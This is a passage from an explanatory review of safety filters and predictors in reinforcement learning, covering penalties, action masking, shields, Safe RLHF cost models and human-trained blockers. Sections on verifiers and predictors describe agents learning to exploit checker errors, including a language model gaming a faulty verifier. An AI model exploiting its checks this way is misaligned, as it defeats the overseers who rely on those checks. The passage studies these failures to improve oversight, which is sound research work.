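| Filter in policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

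Without a remedy, the filter worked better in the environment than in the policy on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with it in the policy failed to converge, as one would expect if aliasing does more damage there. On each task, the policy design with at least one of its two remedies matched or outperformed the environment design with a penalty, according to the researchers' statistical tests.

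The penalty critic did better than the distance loss on the three tasks where safe actions also tend to perform well. The distance loss did better on navigation, where an obstacle always lies between start and goal and the best safe action is usually on the boundary. These rankings are tentative because the results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 points on navigation. The published energy results for the distance loss are also identical for both algorithms, which suggests a copying error.

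Putting the filter in the policy took about 4 to 12 times as much computing time, so the environment design seems the better starting point for a deterministic policy, unless the extra performance is worth the added time.

The other algorithm was A2C, which has a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only state values. Without a penalty, the two designs gave identical results, as the theory predicts. The best penalty raised A2C's return on the pendulum from −177.1 to −24.6 and on the quadrotor from −66.1 to −50.3. But on navigation, even the smallest penalty weight lowered the return from −19.5 to −22.0, and the largest lowered it to −56.1.

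A large penalty also hurt TD3 on the pendulum, where the return fell from −11.5 to −45.5 at a weight of 2. Even without a penalty, the filter had almost never intervened there. In theory, the weight does not affect the best possible return, but it does affect what an agent learns in a limited time.

### Quadrotor training with a filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied the same kind of penalty on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. It had to fly a figure eight while keeping within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The position limits were slightly tighter than the figure eight, so the drone could not follow the path exactly and stay within them. The filter used a model of the drone to plan 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept the drone safe.

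The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method. Some trained without the filter, and some of these received a fixed penalty for each violation. Others trained with the filter, received a penalty of α times the squared correction, and began each episode in a state the filter could keep safe. The table shows their returns in simulation after training, out of a maximum of 250.

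| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The clearest benefit was safety during training. A few violations remained because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it could not find a solution. Return improved less. The best filtered agent scored 7% more than the agent with no filter or penalty, but only 2% more than the best agent with a violation penalty, and that 2% difference is well within the variation between runs. Agents trained with the filter and safe starting states needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return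 of 200, but each training step with the full method took about five times as long.

The returns without the filter show how the penalty changed the agents' own proposals. With α = 0.1, the agent relied so heavily on corrections that its return collapsed without the filter. With α = 10, removing the filter did not change the average return, although agents from every group still violated some constraints. Raising α to 100 lowered the return by about 12 points compared with the best setting.

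The researchers also flew agents trained in simulation on a real drone, five times per setting. With α = 1, the average return was 316.1 out of 375, compared with 311.7 for the agent trained with a violation penalty but no filter and 263.5 for the agent trained with neither. The penalty therefore achieved most of the improvement without filtering during training. The filter on the real drone allowed for model errors of only 0.0515, although the largest measured error was 0.1267. The researchers treated the larger errors as outliers, so the filter's formal guarantee did not cover those cases.

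### Penalties from a faulty predictor

The argument that penalties leave the best return unchanged assumes that the filter never changes a safe action. Suppose actions up to 2 are safe but the predictor still enforces a limit of 1, and the reward equals the executed action. The best safe action is 2. If the agent proposes it, the predictor replaces it with 1 and the agent receives a penalty of w(2 − 1)² = w. The agent learns to propose 1, as if everything above 1 were dangerous, because the penalty does not distinguish a false veto from a correct one.

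At first this makes no difference, because the predictor would have executed 1 anyway. It becomes a disadvantage when the designer corrects the predictor. An agent that was never penalized may still propose 2 or more, and the corrected predictor would then execute 2. The penalized agent keeps proposing 1 until further training changes its policy.

If the agent cannot anticipate the vetoes, the penalty lowers its return immediately. Suppose the predictor has a camera that the agent lacks, so its errors look random to the agent. It replaces proposals between 1 and 2 with 1 half the time, and always replaces higher ones with 1. Without a penalty, the agent's best proposal is 2, which earns 1.5 on average. With a penalty, a proposal u between 1 and 2 earns

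(u + 1)/2 − (w/2)(u − 1)²,

which is highest at u = 1 + 1/(2w) for weights of at least 0.5. With w = 1, the agent proposes 1.5 and its average executed reward falls to 1.25. Larger weights push its proposals even closer to 1.

The penalty doesn't protect against dangers the predictor misses, because the predictor then makes no correction and the agent receives no penalty. In effect, the penalty copies the predictor's boundary into the policy, including its errors. The pendulum and quadrotor experiments provide little evidence about this problem because their filters relied on fairly accurate models. Large systems will often face it because they have to use approximate filters.

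### Gradients under masking

Masking avoids aliasing because the agent can only propose permitted actions. With a fixed list of actions, a policy network typically gives each one a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Masking replaces the score of a forbidden action with a very large negative number, so its probability drops to practically zero and the others rise in proportion.

Huang and Ontañón (2020) gave the first detailed justification for action masking in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. In their example, four actions have equal scores, and the agent picks the first and receives a return of 1. Without a mask, the gradient with respect to the scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the mask forbids the third action, the other three each have a probability of one third, and the gradient becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The mask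 either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, so the masked policy remains differentiable and the policy gradient theorem applies to it. The theorem applies even if the mask is wrong, but the agent then improves only within the actions the mask permits. The agent learns nothing about a masked action, because that action's score gets a gradient of zero.

The algorithm should use the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to update the policy. Using the original probabilities in the updates adds a term that is the same for every permitted action in a state. With exact advantages, this term averages to zero because a policy's average advantage in any state is zero, but it still adds noise.

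Huang and Ontañón tested both versions in a small strategy game where an agent had to harvest resources. With correct masking, the agent earned the full 40 points on all four map sizes. On the largest map, the version with the original probabilities averaged 38.5 points and needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. Agents that received penalties for invalid moves instead of a mask solved only the smallest map and never averaged more than 1 point on the others. This was not a safety test, because the invalid moves were harmless, but it shows that penalties can fail badly when nearly all actions are forbidden.

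Masking continuous actions is harder because there is no list of actions to cross out. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three methods. Their ray mask shrinks the whole action space into the safe set along straight lines from the center of that set. Suppose the possible actions run from −5 to 5 and those up to 1 are safe, so the center of the safe set is −2. Proposals above −2 then become

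−2 + (3/7)(u + 2).

The ray mask turns a proposal of 3 into about 0.14 and a proposal of 3.1 into about 0.19. Different proposals now lead to different actions, so the gradient no longer vanishes. The mask also changes safe proposals, so it is not a perfect filter, but the agent can still reach every safe action and can therefore still achieve the best safe policy's return. The algorithm can use the log-probability of the original proposal because the shrinking does not depend on the policy's parameters.

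The generator mask describes the safe set as a zonotope, a convex shape built from a center and several line segments, and lets the agent choose how far to move along each segment. The distributional mask is most like discrete masking, since it cuts off the policy's probability density outside the safe set and rescales the rest. Its exact gradient includes the derivative of an integral over the safe set, which Stolz and colleagues left out because they could not compute it for zonotopes. With exact advantages, this term would average to zero, as in the discrete case, but PPO uses estimated advantages and probability ratios, so the omission can matter.

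With each of the three masks, PPO learned faster and reached higher final rewards than it did without a mask on a navigation task, two quadrotor tasks and a walking robot. The masks enforced a power limit on the walking robot and safety in the other tasks. All three methods need a convex safe set whose center and boundary the designer can compute in every state. A learned predictor that scores one action at a time does not provide such a set.

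## Can the predictor inform the agent instead of vetoing?

A predictor can inform the agent instead of vetoing its actions. A mistaken warning often does less damage than a mistaken veto because the agent can still choose the safe action that was wrongly flagged. However, the agent can also choose a dangerous action. If the reward leaves out the harm, information makes the agent safe in the long run only if it changes which policy is optimal. Any signal that can change the optimal policy can also lead the agent away from the best safe policy when the predictor is wrong.

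### A penalty on predicted danger

The most direct method is to subtract k times the danger score from the reward. In the three-action example, the long route is then worth 6, the shortcut 10 − 0.3k and the jump 12 − 0.9k.

| k | Long route | Shortcut | Jump | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9.4 | 10.2 | Jump |
| 5 | 6 | 8.5 | 7.5 | Shortcut |
| 20 | 6 | 4 | −6 | Long route |

The agent jumps if k is below about 3.3, takes the shortcut if k is between 3.3 and about 13.3, and takes the long route if k is higher. The shortcut's score of 0.3 is an error, but it does no harm at k = 5, whereas a veto at a threshold of 0.25 makes the agent lose 4 points. The error still leaves the designer fewer workable values of k, because every k above 2.2 would work if the shortcut had its correct score of 0.

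In one respect, a penalty needs a better predictor than a veto does. A veto can block the jump and allow the shortcut whenever the jump has the higher score, because the designer can set the threshold between the two scores. A penalty must outweigh the jump's 2-point advantage over the shortcut but not the shortcut's 4-point advantage over the long route. If the scores are d_J for the jump and d_S for the shortcut, k must lie between 2/(d_J − d_S) and 4/d_S, which is possible only if d_J is more than 1.5 times d_S. With scores of 0.9 and 0.7, a veto threshold of 0.8 gives the best safe policy, but no value of k does.

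A penalty also comes too late to prevent the first accidents. Suppose a Q-learning agent has already learned the values 6, 10 and 12 when the designer adds a penalty with k = 5. If the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate and its step size α is 0.1, it will jump 15 more times before it settles on the shortcut. Each jump has a 0.9 probability of catastrophe, so this means 13 or 14 catastrophes.

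### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) uses such a penalty to stop agents from repeating old mistakes. A deep Q-network usually trains on a store of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, examples of them disappear from the store, and the network can forget that they are bad. Giving a large negative reward for each catastrophe doesn't help, because the network forgets those rewards too.

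Their agent has a second neural network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. The designer only has to recognize a catastrophe after it has happened. The algorithm adds the last few states before the catastrophe to a permanent collection of dangerous states, and the earlier states of the episode to a collection of safe ones. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of states from each collection. When the agent moves to a state s′, the algorithm subtracts λF(s′) from the Q-learning target, where the fear factor λ sets the strength of the penalty.

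Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much this penalty can reduce the return, assuming rewards between 0 and 1 and a return averaged per step. If an optimal policy for the original reward is in dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time, then the best policy under the penalty earns at most λε less on the original reward. This is because the original policy would earn at least its old return minus λε under the penalty, and the best penalized policy earns at least as much as that. Removing the penalties can only raise its return. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step.

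The theorem suits tasks where the reward already favors safe behavior. It is not very informative in the three-action example, because the policy with the highest reward always jumps. The same argument also works if we compare the agent with the best safe policy instead. The penalized agent earns at least the safe policy's return minus λ times the average danger score along the safe policy's path. At k = 5 this guarantees 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 points, and the agent earns 10. As with vetoes, only errors on the best safe policy's path can reduce return. The guarantee does not cover safety, since an agent that jumps at k = 2 satisfies it easily.

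A second theorem covers errors in the learned fear model. For a fixed discount factor, the return lost to these errors is at most proportional to λ(V + log(1/δ))/N, with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of training examples, and V is the model's VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern it can fit. The bound shrinks with more data, but the constant in the proof is 3,200. For a model with V = 1,000 and a million examples, the bound on the fear model's error rate is about 3.2, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

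Lipton and colleagues first tested the method on a simple game in which a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary deep Q-network soon learned to stay on the hill, but after more training it always moved uphill. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the result depended on how early the fear model predicted danger. In the bad runs, it did so only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer keep the pole from falling.

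The researchers also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the agent with the fear model earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes. In *Freeway*, it learned to cross the road, while the ordinary agent never scored. In *Seaquest*, it earned much more reward but lost lives at about the same rate. A higher score therefore does not imply fewer accidents, since a penalty lets the agent trade safety for reward.

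### Shaping that cannot change the optimal policy

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add a reward without changing which policies are optimal. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With a safety predictor, Φ(s) could be −10 times the danger score of state s. The agent then loses reward when the danger rises and regains it when the danger falls.

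Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the policies' ranking stays the same no matter how wrong Φ is.

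Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from rescaling the reward, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment. If a designer instead rewarded the agent whenever its danger score fell but didn't penalize it when the score rose, the agent could collect reward forever by repeatedly walking up to a cliff and backing away.

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it can't correct a reward that omits the harm. Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is −10 times the danger score. An agent that moves from a state with a score of 0 to one with a score of 0.8 loses 8 points. If the next step is a catastrophe that ends the episode, the potential returns to zero and the agent gets the 8 points back. The designer could keep the potential at −10 after a catastrophe, but this would be an ordinary 10-point penalty for catastrophes and could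 change the optimal policy.

Shaping is more useful when the reward includes a penalty for the harm but the penalty comes late. If a crash carries a 50-point penalty, a falling potential can penalize the agent several steps before the crash. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why errors in the potential wear off. A Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by the potential, Φ(s). If both agents choose actions by the differences between their estimates, they also behave identically. The predictor therefore acts like a change to the agent's initial estimates, which experience can correct.

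A bad first guess can still slow learning. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a goal to reach, initial estimates that are too low can make the learning time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Shaping does not change the optimal policy, but if the predictor wrongly gives a high danger score to the only route to the goal, the agent may take a very long time to find that policy.

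### The danger score as an observation

When the agent receives the danger score as an extra observation, the effect depends on what it could already observe. If it observes the full state and the predictor uses only that state, the score adds no information, so the best possible return stays the same. The agent may learn faster because it no longer has to work out the danger from raw images, but if the reward favors the jump, it will learn to jump even when the danger score is 0.9.

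The score can improve the best policy if the predictor has information the agent lacks. Suppose a robot at a corner cannot see whether the way ahead is clear. The way is clear half the time. Going ahead earns 10 if it is clear and −20 if it is not, while waiting earns 2. Without a predictor, the robot should wait, because going ahead earns −5 on average. Suppose a predictor with a camera around the corner is right 90% of the time in either case. When it reports that the way is clear, going ahead earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. The robot should go ahead after such a report and wait otherwise, which earns 4.5 on average.

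If the predictor were right only 70% of the time, going ahead after a favorable report would earn 1, so the robot would do better to ignore the report and wait. The main advantage of an observation over a veto is that a bad predictor cannot lower the best possible return, because the agent can ignore it. Like the camera, the remaining risk budget in the river example helps because the robot's position alone does not determine the best action.

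Bignold and colleagues argue, however, that treating an outside source of advice as just another part of the environment handicaps the agent unnecessarily, because it must learn what the advice means, which its designer could have built in. When the advice is a danger score, the robot learns that warnings matter by going ahead after some of them and colliding.

### Making dangerous actions less likely

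Another method changes the probabilities of the agent's actions without forbidding any of them. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, multiply the policy's probability for each action by the estimated probability that the action is safe, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) P(safe|s, a) / P_π(safe|s).

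The denominator P_π(safe|s) is the probability that an action drawn from the original policy is safe. The shield estimates the safety of each action by combining neural networks that detect hazards with logical rules from the designer. The rules need not describe the whole environment.

Yang's AIhub article *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023) works through an example with a self-driving car. The sensors give a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a probability of 0.9 that accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

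| Action | Original probability | Probability of safety | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The car's overall probability of acting safely rises from 0.59 to 0.76. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never lowers this probability. However, the proof relies on the shield's own estimates, so the actual danger could rise if those estimates are wrong. The remaining 24% crash risk is also far too high for a car, and a veto on accelerating would work better here.

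Reweighting alone does not change the optimal policy if every action has some estimated chance of being safe, because the agent can learn to compensate. In the three-action example, the estimated probabilities of safety are 0.1 for the jump and 1 and 0.7 for the other two actions. If the policy gives the jump a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest equally, the shield lowers the jump's probability only to 0.92. If the policy gives the jump 0.999, the shield lowers that to 0.99. Since the jump has the highest reward, training pushes the agent toward such policies.

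Yang and colleagues recognize that their shield may encourage actions that are unsafe but rewarding. They therefore add a safety loss, −α log P_π⁺(safe|s), which penalizes the reweighted policy for being unsafe. This loss can change the optimal policy. In the three-action example, the best policy always jumps if α is at most 0.33, always takes the shortcut if α is between about 2.3 and 9.3, and always takes the long route if α is at least 13.3. For values of α between these ranges, it mixes two of the actions.

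Unlike a penalty in the reward, the safety loss can teach the agent about an action it has never taken. The shield estimates the safety of every available action, so the gradient can make the jump less likely before the agent has jumped. If the safety of every action is known with certainty, every estimate is 0 or 1 and reweighting becomes masking. Yang and colleagues prove convergence to an optimal policy only for this case.

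In their experiments, the agents had to either collect stars while avoiding fires, which stood still in *Stars* and moved in *Pacman*, or drive around a track without touching the grass. The hazard sensors were neural networks with an accuracy above 99%. The table gives the return and the number of violations for each agent, both scaled for each task. The rejecting shield rounded the sensor readings to 0 or 1 and blocked every action it classified as unsafe.

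| Task | No shield: return, violations | Rejecting shield | Probabilistic shield with safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stars* | 0.68, 0.90 | 0.61, 0.00 | 0.74, 0.01 |
| *Stars*, random movement errors | 0.50, 0.89 | 0.43, 0.59 | 0.46, 0.35 |
| *Pacman*, one ghost | 0.74, 0.92 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.65 |
| *Pacman*, two ghosts | 0.56, 0.82 | 0.46, 0.67 | 0.62, 0.59 |
| Driving, smooth track | 0.77, 0.60 | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.83, 0.18 |
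| Driving, winding track | 0.58, 0.55 | 0.67, 0.51 | 0.74, 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield had the fewest violations on every task except the first, where the rejecting shield had slightly fewer. The difference was largest in driving. The sensors could detect grass beside the car but did not account for the car's momentum, so an action that looked safe could still carry the car off the track. On the smooth track, the rejecting shield caused more violations than having no shield at all. Yang and colleagues chose the value of α with the fewest violations for each task, which favors their method somewhat.

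The results depended heavily on α, the weight on the safety loss. On the first *Stars* task, raising α from 0 to 1 cut violations from 0.29 to 0.01, but at α = 5 violations rose to 0.50 and the return fell from 0.74 to 0.17. A heavier safety loss should make the optimal policy safer, so training probably failed at α = 5.

Looking farther ahead also reduced violations on a *Pacman* task, from 0.82 with a one-step shield to 0.57 with a three-step shield. But the logical rules grew so complicated that one evaluation of a four-step shield took 27 seconds.

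*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this calculation by learning the safety of whole maneuvers, such as driving to the next intersection. A neural network estimates the probability that every step of a maneuver will be safe. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate toward the product of that step's safety and the estimated safety of the remaining steps. The agent then chooses among maneuvers with reweighted probabilities. The correct estimates do not depend on how the agent chooses maneuvers, so the network can learn from data collected by any policy.

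They tested the method on two city maps. On the smaller one, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of being forced to repeat its last action, so it had to avoid pedestrians well in advance. Compared with a one-step probabilistic shield, the new method reduced violations by 75% when the network learned alongside the agent and by 98% when it had learned beforehand. The 98% figure seems to leave out any violations during the earlier data collection. The sensors and rules were free of errors. Each violation ended the episode without a reward, so the reward already favored safe behavior. The experiment therefore does not show whether reweighting could restrain an agent whose reward favored dangerous behavior.

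### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

A Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The designer chooses a limit d on the expected cost, which here could be the average danger score. The algorithm raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below d. The agent maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost.

The limit applies to an average, so it can permit occasional disasters. In the three-action example with d = 0.4, the best policy takes the shortcut in five episodes out of six and jumps in the sixth. The average score is 0.4, and the true probability of catastrophe is 15% per episode. If the designer corrected the shortcut's score from 0.3 to 0 without changing the limit, the agent could jump in 44% of episodes, raising the probability of catastrophe to 40%. Correcting a false alarm can therefore make the agent more dangerous,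 because the limit only makes sense relative to the predictor's scores.

How fast λ changes also matters. Ascari and colleagues used a multiplier as one of their comparison methods. On the larger map with a cost limit of zero, the agent earned a return of 0.607 but committed 817 violations when λ changed slowly. When λ changed 15 times as fast, the agent committed 206 violations but never reached the goal. With every fixed penalty from 0.1 to 1 point per violation, the agent also failed to reach the goal on the same map and still committed about 140 violations.

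### Cost models for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which adds a cost model that learns from comparisons of how harmful responses are. The cost model is a safety predictor separate from the language model. It estimates how harmful a response is and influences the language model only through training.

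Ideally, every response would have an acceptable cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so Safe RLHF and many later methods limit only the expected cost. They usually do this by multiplying the cost by a multiplier λ and subtracting the result from the reward. A response with a reward of 5 and a cost of 2 is then worth 3 if λ = 1, and −1 if λ = 3. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps λ during training, which keeps the penalty bounded, but a cap that is too low may not enforce the limit. In the three-action example, an agent whose λ was capped at 3 would always jump.

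Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, identify two kinds of error in the cost model of Safe RLHF, the first of which comes from learning by comparison. If two responses are both harmless, the model must still give one a higher cost. The model also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, but k responses have only k labels, compared with k(k − 1)/2 possible comparisons. They construct an example with five responses in which the ten comparisons outweigh the labels and push a safe response into the unsafe range.

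The second error is sensitivity to keywords. A novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, and a harmless reply that suggested calling a locksmith received a cost of 0.80, which counted as unsafe. A refusal to help someone obtain sensitive information from government databases received 0.70, apparently because it called the request dangerous and unethical. Harmful responses that avoid such words can receive low costs.

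These errors affect what the language model learns to write. If the cost model gives a refusal 0.7 and a harmful answer without suspicious words 0.2, the penalty favors the harmful answer, and raising λ widens the gap. A multiplier can strengthen a weak penalty but can't fix scores that are in the wrong order. If the cost model instead adds 0.1 to every response's score, a fixed penalty leaves the ranking unchanged, but a multiplier enforces a limit 0.1 stricter than the designer intended.

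Pandit and colleagues replace the comparisons with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, and the multiplier with a fixed weight λ on the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. According to their theorem, if rewards lie between −R and R, a weight of at least R/ε keeps this excess below ε. The usual argument gives R/ε only if rewards are never negative. Otherwise the weight has to be twice as large, because switching from a safe response to an unsafe one can raise the reward by up to 2R. They trained their models with a moderate weight set without reference to R, so the theorem does not guarantee that those models are safe.

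Their classifier agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. On both helpfulness and harmlessness, human evaluators preferred their model's responses to those of existing methods in about 60% of comparisons. The improvement is moderate, and part of the evidence comes from prompts and responses that the researchers assembled themselves. The theorem also limits the cost that the classifier predicts, so a harmful response that the classifier labels safe counts as safe under the guarantee.

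Other successors enforce the limit more strictly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that requires the expected cost to stay within the limit with high confidence, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates each response. Stricter enforcement helps when the training procedure fails to meet the limit, but it also makes the language model follow the cost model's mistakes more closely.

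## What happens when agent and predictor change each other's data?

A safety predictor that passes every test before the agent starts training can become unreliable during training, because the agent proposes different actions as it learns. The predictor also determines which actions the agent can try, and therefore which outcomes can be recorded. If the designer retrains the predictor on those records, the agent and predictor each learn from data that the other has affected. The earlier convergence proofs then no longer apply, because they assume a fixed predictor.

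### Why accuracy before training may not last

A predictor's test score is an average over the situations in the test set. Suppose a car's predictor misses 0.1% of dangerous proposals on dry roads and 20% on wet ones, and 1% of the dangerous proposals in the test set come from wet roads. It then misses about 0.3% overall. If the agent finds a faster route where half of its dangerous proposals occur on wet roads, the predictor will miss about 10% of them, even though the predictor hasn't changed. Researchers call this change in the mix of situations distribution shift.

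Training can also push the agent toward the predictor's mistakes. Suppose 200 dangerous actions each earn more than any safe action, and the predictor has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. The probability that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. An agent that tries them all will probably find one that gets through and then take it in every episode, even though the predictor blocks 198 of the 200 on average.

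The agent can only exploit an error it can find. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this problem in the automatic verifiers that grade language models' answers during training. A verifier accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a safety predictor missing a danger. In one case, a verifier wrongly accepted any answer with a feature the model could easily produce, and the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

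An agent can still benefit from exploiting an inconsistent error if vetoes reduce its reward only a little. In the three-action example with the shortcut as the fallback, if the predictor allows the jump half the time, proposing the jump earns 11 on average, more than the 10 for proposing the shortcut.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) discusses a related problem for agents that train in an imperfect world model. It calls a model safe only if the model never reverses the true ranking of two policies. High average accuracy does not guarantee this.

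A false veto, like the one on the shortcut at a threshold of 0.25, keeps the agent from collecting evidence that the veto is wrong, whereas an accident can reveal a missed danger.

For example, suppose an action causes harm 2% of the time and the designer accepts risks of up to 5%. The predictor estimates the risk as the share of past attempts that ended in harm. If the first accident happens within the first 19 attempts, the estimate rises above 5% and the predictor vetoes the action. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.32. Later accidents can also push the estimate above 5%, so the total probability of a veto is at least this high. The veto is permanent because the agent stops trying the action, so its record never changes. If the predictor had instead underestimated the risk, further attempts would have corrected the estimate.

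The designer can get the missing evidence by having a person review vetoed proposals or by testing them in a simulator. Another option is to let a small share of vetoed actions through, but some of them may be dangerous. The predictor with 99% sensitivity and specificity vetoed 10,980 of a million proposals, 990 of them correctly. Letting through a random 1% of these vetoed actions would reveal about 100 safe ones, but it would also execute about 10 dangerous ones. With the 10 that the predictor had already missed, the total would double to about 20.

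### A blocker trained on human vetoes

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an agent could learn Atari games without a single catastrophe. At first, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty instead of the reward. The researchers recorded each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.

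This phase lasted about four hours in *Pong* and four and a half overall. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It took over for the next 12 to 24 hours while the game ran at normal speed.

The Blocker's threshold was chosen to avoid missed dangers, even if that meant more false vetoes. The threshold can start very low and be raised until the agent can learn the task. If the agent learns nothing, that is indirect evidence that it may be facing too many false vetoes, but it does not show which vetoes are wrong.

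Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so the researchers chose one event in each of the three games to count as a catastrophe. The agent could avoid all three at the last moment, so the person overseeing it did not have to be good at the games.

| Game | Catastrophe | Response to a veto | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | Paddle moves up | None |
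| *Space Invaders* | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Same action without firing | None |
| *Road Runner* | Agent loses a life on the first level | Agent chooses again | 0.0001 per frame |

Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, and in *Road Runner* their rate was 0.005 per frame, 50 times the rate under the Blocker. Another group of agents received large penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked their actions after the human phase. They had far fewer catastrophes than the agents without oversight, but their rate did not seem to approach zero in any game. The agents with the Blocker appeared to learn faster than this group and earned much higher rewards, so the vetoes did not noticeably hold them back.

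The Blocker for *Pong* also stopped every catastrophe when used with other agents, including one that had previously received rewards for entering the forbidden zone. This is a demanding test of distribution shift, and it suggests that the Blocker had learned the rule itself, though the rule was simple.

The original agent's proposals also kept shifting after it mastered *Pong*. The probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, and it still proposed about one catastrophe per 100 episodes. When the researchers stopped the agent's learning, that rate fell to 0.3 per 100. They attribute the difference to catastrophic forgetting, the problem Lipton and colleagues designed their fear model to address.

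The catastrophes in *Road Runner* were more varied, and the first Blocker failed there. The death rate was low early in training, but after 16 million frames it rose almost to that of the agent without oversight. Losing a life can increase the total score in this game, and the agent came to propose actions that the Blocker misjudged. Tests during the first 16 million frames would mostly have looked reassuring.

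Saunders and colleagues then found mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and trained it again, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The retrained Blocker still allowed about 100 deaths per million frames. The researchers could tell that the Blocker was failing because the game shows when a life is lost. In a real application, the designer would need a way to notice harm without relying on the Blocker.

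### Why better agents need more human labor

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend on oversight as

C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time per observation, N is the number of catastrophic proposals the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic proposal. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent at that stage would take about 110 days. Training a predictor takes much longer when the agent already behaves well, because the agent produces so few examples of danger.

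Dangers that the agent reaches only late in training also increase the time a person must spend watching it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. The researchers conclude that their method, as implemented, would not scale to such games.

The vetoes also affected where the agent went. In *Space Invaders*, it started on the left side of the screen. After the person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. It rarely went under the other two barriers, so the Blocker had no examples from there. Waiting for the agent to go there often enough would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the center or on the right instead.

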